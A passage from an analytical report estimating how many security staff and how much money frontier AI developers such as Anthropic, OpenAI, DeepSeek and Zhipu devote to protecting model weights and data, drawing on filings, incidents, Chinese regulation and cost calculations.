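A team of 24 would be almost a quarter of MiniMax's staff outside research and development. The company also has a lot of customer data for its size, with 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025 according to Reuters, or about 72,000 per employee. One of its main products is Talkie, an app for conversations with AI characters, where users may write things they want to keep private. KGI (2026), a stockbroker, warns that revenue depends heavily on Talkie, so a leak of those conversations could do serious commercial damage. MiniMax therefore has a good reason to spend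 on security, but these facts don't show that it does.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and the large Chinese groups

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, is privately held and publishes no accounts. According to press reports in early 2025, it had fewer than 200 employees. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, has a few hundred, according to similar reports. The number of security staff at either company is not known. If DeepSeek had 160 employees, RAND's minimum of 24 security staff would be 15% of its workforce.

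The best direct evidence about DeepSeek's security is a database that researchers at Wiz, a cloud security firm, found open to the internet in January 2025. Wiz examined the company's public systems after DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January and its app became, within days, the most downloaded in Apple's American store. Anyone who discovered the database could take full control of it, and it held more than a million lines of activity logs, including users' chat histories and secret keys. TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history* reports that the researchers found it "within minutes" through two unusual open ports, the numbered entry points for network connections. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it, and international news outlets covered the exposure (for example, Nolan, 2025, *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information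 exposed, including users’ chat histories*).

The exposure is strong evidence that DeepSeek's basic defences had a serious gap that month. An amateur could have found the database, and even SL1 defences should stop amateurs. But the exposure is weak evidence of the security team's size, because one person can set up regular automatic scans of the company's own internet addresses, which would have found the open ports. DeepSeek may have had nobody doing this work, or a few people overwhelmed by a sudden rise in users. The incident is also nearly two years old, so the company has had time to hire.

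Western developers make this mistake too. The xAI key stayed usable for two months, even though GitGuardian, a firm that looks for leaked keys, had warned the employee early on. In July 2026, three researchers reached OpenAI's main code repository, although OpenAI had far more staff and money than DeepSeek. DeepSeek's open database was an easier target, however.

As with Google and Meta, it is hard to tell how much of the large Chinese groups' security resources go to AI. Alibaba had about 124,000 employees in March 2025, and ByteDance has more than 100,000, but there is no known count of the security staff who protect their Qwen and Doubao models. Earlier research on Chinese developers' job postings did not count security roles separately.

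ByteDance's one detailed disclosure about security resources concerns its subsidiary TikTok. In March 2023 TikTok told the US Congress that it had spent about $1.5 billion on Project Texas, a plan to keep American users' data out of reach of staff in China, and that the unit responsible had nearly 1,500 employees. That is more security staff than anyone has proposed for a frontier developer. The headcount can't be used to estimate how many people protect Doubao, but it shows that a Chinese company can publish such a number when a government with power over its business demands one.

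ByteDance has also suffered insider sabotage. In 2024 it dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of a research model, and it later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The company denied that its commercial models were affected. The intern's ability to disrupt a training run suggests weak limits on internal access, at least in that research group. A larger detection team would not necessarily have fixed this weakness.

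### What open weights change

Developers that publish a model's weights no longer have to keep them secret. KGI classes DeepSeek and Zhipu as open developers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as closed. It also classes Meta as open because of Llama, but this is out of date. Meta has moved on to a newer family of models, Muse. The Beijing government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) lists a growing presence in open-source software as one of three advantages that attract international investors to Chinese developers.

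Publishing weights removes only part of a developer's security work, because a developer that keeps training always has an unreleased model to protect. If it releases each model three months after training and starts the next one immediately, it always has something worth stealing. It still needs somebody on duty at all hours and nearly the same controls on its training systems as a closed developer. After release, it no longer has to protect copies of the model, including those run by other companies, whereas a closed developer has to protect every copy on every server for as long as the model is worth stealing.

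Besides publishing model files, Zhipu sells models that run on customers' own equipment or private cloud, which brought in 73.7% of its 2025 revenue. These customers protect the machines and most of the data themselves, and pay for doing so. KGI describes this as a trade-off between data security and the cost and difficulty of operating the model, and lists banks, hospitals and government bodies among the suitable buyers. Even when such a model is not public, its weights are on hardware that Zhipu does not control, so Zhipu's security staff cannot protect that copy.

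This is changing. Revenue from Zhipu's cloud service, where the company runs the models, almost quadrupled in 2025, and its platform had more than 4 million registered users by March 2026. Zhipu therefore has more customer data to protect. However, it rents most of its computing, and its capital spending fell by 84% in 2025 because it switched from leasing equipment to buying computing as a service. Its suppliers therefore presumably handle the physical security that SpaceX has to arrange in Memphis.

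Algorithmic secrets remain valuable after a developer publishes a model, since the weights reveal little about the data and methods that produced them. Developers that publish their methods soon after inventing them have fewer secrets to protect and need fewer people to catch leaks. Knowledge Atlas Technology (Zhipu) names several of its training methods in its results announcement, including one for keeping expensive chips busy during reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek has described many of its own in technical papers. But such developers may hold back the most useful details. Zhipu says it has adapted its models so thoroughly to Chinese chips that they run about as efficiently as on the best foreign ones. American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to those foreign chips, so the details of that work would be valuable to Zhipu's domestic competitors.

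Developers that publish their weights also have to guard against tampering. Someone who altered or replaced a published file could affect every organisation that downloads it. To prevent this, developers need to sign their files and strictly control who can publish them. This is much less work than keeping terabytes of weights secret, but a failure could do a lot of damage.

A small security team is a reasonable choice for a developer that publishes its model weights, but it could become a weakness if the developer stops. The developer would quickly need protections it had done without, and its team might be too small for its first closed model. Vetting staff and rebuilding research tools also takes longer than deciding not to publish.

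### The state's part in protection

China's government takes a more direct role in companies' security than the American government does. Under its graded protection scheme, companies classify each computer system from level 1 to level 5 according to the harm that damage to it would cause. They must register systems at level 2 and above with the police, and an approved firm must assess level 3 systems every year.

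These levels are easy to confuse with RAND's, but RAND's SL3 is defined by the attackers a system should stop, while China's level 3 is based on how much harm a system's failure could do to the public or the state. Like the American certifications described earlier, a level 3 certificate shows that a company has met a list of controls for one system. It doesn't show whether the company could withstand an organised criminal group.

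The Chinese standard sets a minimum number of security staff, which the Western safety frameworks no longer do. A company with a level 3 system must have at least one full-time security administrator who holds no other job. This hardly constrains developers of the size discussed here, but it is a legal requirement, and American law sets no minimum.

The state also affects which attackers a company plans for. RAND's top security levels, and most American discussion of them, focus mainly on China. Chinese developers have reason to fear the United States, since leaked documents published in 2014 described how the US National Security Agency had broken into the networks of the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. Neither country's developers can realistically shut out their own government. Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese developer's security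 staff would not be expected to keep their own intelligence services out. American developers can contest a government demand in court, but that work falls to lawyers rather than security engineers.

Travel limits are one way the state can protect a developer without adding to its payroll. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid visiting the United States. The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. If they are right, the restrictions reduce the chance that a researcher accidentally reveals secrets abroad, and they require almost no security staff. They also burden employees and may make it harder for the company to hire people who want to travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose travel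 limits only for the highest levels of protection of algorithmic secrets, so a few Chinese developers may be ahead of American ones in this respect.

Chinese developers also do a kind of security work that has no close American equivalent. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep prohibited content out of their models' answers, including content that the authorities consider a threat to the state. A technical standard issued in 2024 called for a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and enough monitoring staff for the size of the service.

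The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese developer's advertisement for an *anquan* specialist could be for someone who hunts intruders or someone who checks a model's answers for forbidden political content. Only the first job belongs in the narrow count. American developers also mix the two kinds of work, as Meta's 40,000 shows, but English has separate words for them, which sometimes helps a reader tell them apart. Counting every *anquan* job would make Chinese developers appear to spend heavily on protecting themselves, when much of the effort may go into controlling what their models write.

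### Differences in disclosure

Some of the apparent gap between Western and Chinese developers comes from differences in what becomes public. There is no known Chinese counterpart to Anthropic's former 5 to 10% staffing expectation and its 8% share, or to the flow of leaked emails and resignation letters from OpenAI. Those leaks depend on reporters whom employees trust and on some legal protection for people who speak out. A Chinese employee who told a foreign newspaper about weak security would take a much greater risk, so the lack of such accounts from Alibaba or Moonshot is very weak evidence that their staff are satisfied with security.

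Chinese rules also keep many flaws out of public view. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rules restrict researchers from publishing details before a fix is ready and from passing unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese security firm that found an open database at a Chinese developer would be much less free than Wiz to write about it. Wiz sells cloud security and gained publicity by examining a company that was getting worldwide attention that week. Which incidents at Chinese developers become known probably depends on which developers attract foreign researchers' attention.

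American rules do not guarantee much disclosure either, as OpenAI's long silence about its 2023 intrusion shows. Chinese companies are more open about employee misconduct. ByteDance has published regular notices about employees it dismissed for offenses such as taking bribes or leaking confidential information, and has named some of them. American developers seldom publish anything similar, so a search for insider cases may find more at ByteDance than at a Western company that had just as many.

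Western and Chinese developers' written promises are more similar than a search in English suggests. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed AI safety commitments through an industry association, promising to set up teams responsible for safety and to protect their infrastructure. Like nearly all the Western frameworks, the commitments specify no staff numbers or budget.

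Searching in English also biases the comparison. A search for "insider risk" finds the investigators at OpenAI and Anthropic, but a Chinese company may put the same work in a discipline or anti-corruption department, under a title that no English keyword would match. Chinese staff are also more likely to use domestic professional networks and messaging apps than LinkedIn. If a profile search found 100 security staff at Anthropic and three at Moonshot, the gap would mostly reflect where the two companies' employees post their work history.

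## What range of figures fits the evidence?

Anthropic probably has between 130 and 530 people working on security, depending on who is counted, and probably spends between $250 million and $1.25 billion a year on it. These ranges depend on several assumptions that outsiders can't check. OpenAI's ranges are more than twice as wide, and the evidence isn't enough to give a range for any other developer.

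### Anthropic's security staff

The staff estimate is a single multiplication:

security staff = total headcount × security share

The headcount of about 5,300 is reliable because Anthropic gave it in a prospectus, where a false figure could bring lawsuits. The share of employees who work in security is much less certain. Anthropic once expected security to need 5 to 10% of employees. That expectation is closest to the middle count and gives 265 to 530 people.

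Nobody appears to have published a share for the narrow count of core security staff. In the invented company used earlier, core staff were half of the middle count. The same ratio at Anthropic would put core staff at 2.5 to 5% of the company, or 133 to 265 people.

The low end has some support. In November 2024 Amodei said that Anthropic had grown from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year, according to the investment research publisher Contrary Research. The 8% share Anthropic reported in May 2024 would be 76 people at a company of 950. That team would now be 1.4% of staff if it had not grown, but Anthropic has clearly hired security specialists since. The high end has weaker support. Ladish counted a few dozen security staff in early 2024, and 36 people at a company of 400 would be 9%. The narrow share may therefore have been well above 5% then, though small companies need a larger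 share.

| Count | Security share | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| Narrow | 2.5 to 5% | 133 to 265 |
| Middle | 5 to 10% | 265 to 530 |
| Reassigned in late 2026, counted separately | Not applicable | Unknown part of 124 or more |

The last row is the sum of the "dozens" of people Anthropic moved first, counted as at least 24, and the more than 100 who followed. The broad count would also include Anthropic's permanent safeguards and alignment staff, but there is no reliable current figure for them.

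The age of the 5 to 10% share matters because Anthropic has grown so fast. Financial Express reports that headcount rose by about 170% in the year to September 2026, which implies about 1,960 employees a year earlier. That share would have been 48 to 95 people in November 2024 and 98 to 196 in September 2025. Applying it to today's headcount assumes that Anthropic has added about 220 to 435 security staff in under two years.

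### The yearly cost of a security employee

California requires employers to post salary ranges but not the value of shares, so job advertisements leave out a large part of the cost. OpenAI's November 2026 advertisement for a senior security investigator offered $230,400 to $500,000, plus shares and a bonus. Engineers who protect model weights might earn more or less.

Anthropic's accounts give an average for all employees. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, the company spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, of which an estimated $1.1 billion was pay in shares. At a yearly rate, the cost per person is:

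$1.711 billion / 5,300 × 4 = $1.29 million

Without the shares, it is:

$0.611 billion / 5,300 × 4 = $0.46 million

The second figure includes bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. It falls in the upper half of OpenAI's posted range, so $0.5 million is a reasonable cash cost for an experienced specialist at either company.

Both averages are slightly too low. Teknofilo's Spanish article *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado* notes that the calculation uses headcount at the end of the quarter, when the company was largest. If Anthropic grew steadily over the year, its average headcount during the quarter was about 4,700, and the cost per person was about $1.45 million instead of $1.29 million.

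A larger omission is restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that employees receive once they meet certain conditions. Most of Anthropic's required both four years of service and the company's listing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that Anthropic had recorded no expense for these units by 30 June because it could not yet treat the listing as probable. Anthropic said it would start recording them in the quarter when the offering closed. The company listed on 19 November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), so its fourth-quarter accounts should show a sudden rise in pay expense even if it hired nobody.

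Teknofilo gives the amounts. Had the offering closed on 30 September, Anthropic would have recorded $8.2 billion at once and another $24.1 billion over an average of about two years. Spread evenly, the second amount costs:

$24.1 billion / 2 / 5,300 = $2.27 million per employee per year

Adding cash pay brings the total to about $2.7 million. Security engineers may cost less than this, because AI researchers probably receive a disproportionate part of the shares and non-employees hold some of the units. But the cost could also be higher. The amount Anthropic would have recorded at once rose from $2.9 billion at the end of June to $8.2 billion three months later, an increase of $1 million per employee. Companies often record more of this expense in the early years of an award, so one quarter is a poor guide to a typical year.

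| What the figure includes | Yearly cost per person |
|---|---:|
| Salary, bonus, benefits and payroll taxes | $0.5 million |
| The above, plus shares recorded before the listing | $1.3 million |
| Cash pay, plus restricted stock units | $2.7 million |

The recorded cost also differs from what the shares are worth to the employee. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that Anthropic priced its shares at $83 and that they opened the next day at $111.50. An engineer's existing shares were then worth a third more than the offering price, but the company's expense for them did not change, because accounting rules generally fix that expense when the company grants the award.

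### Anthropic's security spending

If *n* is the number of security staff, *w* the yearly pay of each, *t* the cost of tools, outside services and facilities per security employee, *C* the company's yearly computing bill and *c* the part of that bill that goes on security, then:

security spending = *n* × (*w* + *t*) + *c* × *C*

There is no published figure for *t*. The calculation below uses $0.25 million, about half of cash pay, and tests values from $0.1 million to $0.5 million. These values exclude most of the cost of guarding data centres. Denain and Hutcheson found Anthropic job adverts for people to oversee data centres that outside partners design and build. Those partners' prices presumably include fences and guards, so that cost is part of the computing bill.

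At the third-quarter rate, the computing bill is $39.4 billion a year. The calculation uses an assumed security share of 0.5%, or $197 million, with 0.1% and 1% as alternatives. Anthropic's use of Claude gives a rough check on that share. According to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, first exceeded its cash pay bill in April 2026. If 265 security staff use Claude as heavily as their colleagues, they would use at least $122 million worth a year, or 0.3% of the computing bill. Customer prices overstate what the usage costs Anthropic, but usage has probably grown a lot since April. Activity logs and the restricted clusters would add to the total.

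The base case uses 265 people, the top of the narrow range and the bottom of the middle one:

265 × ($1.3 million + $0.25 million) + 0.5% × $39.4 billion = $608 million a year

Setting every assumption to its lowest value, then to its highest, gives a range of $120 million to $1.24 billion for the narrow count and $200 million to $2.09 billion for the middle count.

All of these figures fit within Anthropic's accounts. Excluding computing, the base case costs about $308 million over nine months. Anthropic's non-computing costs were $15.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or $13.6 billion without the $2.1 billion of donation expenses that CNN Chile reports. The highest case would use about 9% of the $13.6 billion, and part of its cost is shares that the accounts did not yet include.

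The personnel bill, $4.863 billion for the nine months, is a tighter limit on pay. At $1.3 million each, 530 people would account for about a tenth of it. This is a weak check because the $1.3 million comes from dividing the same bill by the number of employees. A tenth of the staff at average pay will always cost about a tenth of the bill.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others at their base values.

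| Assumption | Range tested | Yearly spending | Spread |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Unpriced delay | Idle computing of $0 to $900 million | $610 million to $1.51 billion | $900 million |
| Definition of security staff | 133 to 530 people | $400 million to $1.02 billion | $620 million |
| Pay in shares | $0.5 million to $2.7 million per person | $400 million to $980 million | $580 million |
| Age of the share | 184 to 424 people | $480 million to $850 million | $370 million |
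| Security's part of computing | 0.1% to 1% | $450 million to $810 million | $360 million |
| Tools, services and facilities | $0.1 million to $0.5 million per person | $570 million to $670 million | $110 million |
| Temporary moves | 0 to 50 person-years | $610 million to $670 million | $60 million |
| Group-level security | Not applicable to Anthropic | $610 million | None |

The delay to the training run has the largest effect on the estimate and the weakest evidence. The $900 million figure comes from the earlier example, which assumes that Anthropic reused none of the computing it had set aside, but the company probably did reuse much of it.

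The definition of security staff matters next most. The 265 people could be either the narrow count or the middle count, and the middle count could be twice the narrow one. The age of the share matters less, but only because the row compares two moderate cases. The lower case, 184 people, comes from the invented company with a fixed minimum team, and the higher case assumes that the 8% share from 2024 still holds.

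Temporary moves look small because the table measures work over a year. Anthropic's two moves come to about 50 person-years if they last three months and six weeks. A headcount taken in December 2026 could include all 124 or more of the reassigned staff, which would raise the figure of 265 by almost half.

The order of importance changes for other purposes. For a headcount, the definition matters most, followed by the age of the share and temporary moves. Pay in stock and the delay don't matter. For a developer inside a larger company, group-level security may matter most, since the choice of rule changed the result of the SpaceX example more than fourfold.

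The assumptions are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest. If their errors are independent, we can square how far each one moves the estimate from the $608 million base case, add the squares and take the square root. For definition, shares, age, computing and tools, this gives about $360 million below the base case and $640 million above it, or a range of $250 million to $1.25 billion, leaving out the delay. The real range could be wider, since definition and age both affect the security share and their errors may not be independent.

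### OpenAI

Without a public prospectus from OpenAI, an outsider has to estimate its headcount and then borrow Anthropic's security share.

An anonymous tracker listed 749 openings at OpenAI in August 2026. Anthropic had about twelve employees for every opening, and the same ratio would give OpenAI about 9,000 employees. That is probably too high, because in March Olson counted just over 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together, and Anthropic alone probably had about 3,200 by then. At the low end, 4,000 employees would mean OpenAI has grown by a little over half each year since late 2024, when it had 1,700, which is much slower than in the year before that.

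| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total headcount | 5,300 | 4,000 to 9,000 |
| Narrow count | 133 to 265 | 100 to 450 |
| Middle count | 265 to 530 | 200 to 900 |
| Yearly spending, with every assumption at an extreme | $120 million to $2.09 billion | $80 million to $3.05 billion |
| Highest spending divided by lowest | About 18 | About 40 |

The spending row also uses Anthropic's cost per person. Its computing figure is OpenAI's 2025 payments to Microsoft, about $17 billion, because there is no comparable figure for 2026.

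Even this table understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that OpenAI divides its staff as Anthropic once expected to. If the middle count could be anywhere from 3 to 12% of OpenAI's staff, the range becomes 120 to 1,080 people. The number of people in the security sprint does not narrow this range, because it includes people from other departments as well as security staff.

### Developers without a defensible range

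For Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory, xAI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, an outsider would have to make up both the size of the central security department and the AI unit's share of it.

Public evidence gives at least rough headcounts for the four smaller Chinese developers, but not the share of their staff who work on security. Nothing suggests that any of them follows RAND's staffing rule. Applying Anthropic's share to them would be less reliable than applying it to OpenAI, because a developer that publishes its weights may need a smaller security team. At most, the evidence supports an upper limit on what Zhipu pays its security staff, set by its pay bill.

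### Sources that repeat one another

Several sources can agree on a figure because they all took it from the same place. For example, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives Anthropic's average cost per employee as $106,920 a month, while TechRadar and Teknofilo give a little over $107,000. All three articles took the quarterly cost and the headcount of 5,300 from Anthropic's filing. Their averages differ because Kabir's uses a cost rounded to $1.7 billion, while the other uses the unrounded $1.711 billion. The articles confirm that the filing contains those numbers, but they don't show that the average applies to security engineers.

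The headcount of about 5,300 reported by thezvi, Financial Express and TechRadar also comes from the prospectus. Relying on one source matters little here, because a company knows how many people it employs.

Dependence between sources is a bigger problem for the security share. Four figures seem to support roughly 5 to 10%: Anthropic's 8%, its later range, RAND's 5% rule and Ladish's few dozen staff. Anthropic published the first two, and the other two come from people with links to the company or to each other, so all four may largely reflect how Anthropic staffed security in 2024.

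How much this matters depends on how closely the errors move together. Suppose there are *k* estimates, each with a typical error of *e*, and the correlation between any two errors is *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The typical error of their average is then:

*e* × √((1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*)

Averaging four unrelated estimates, each with error *e*, reduces the error to half of *e*. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the error falls only to 92% of *e*, so the last three sources add almost nothing. One figure from OpenAI, or from an auditor of either company, would be more useful than several more repetitions of Anthropic's figure.

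### Size and adequacy

The ranges don't show whether Anthropic has enough security staff. Under RAND's rule, a company of its size needs at least 265 people at SL3. Nearly all of the narrow range falls below that number and nearly all of the middle range falls above it, so the answer depends largely on whether infrastructure engineers count. The base case of 265 meets the rule exactly, but only because it uses the same 5% as the rule.

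Higher spending does not necessarily buy more protection. Raising the cost per person from $0.5 million to $2.7 million adds about $580 million a year to the base case without adding any engineers. An extra $200 million for computing could pay for agents that search the company's code for flaws, or for storing logs that nobody reads. A developer at the bottom of the range that gives only 50 people access to its weights could be harder to steal from than one at the top that gives access to 1,000.
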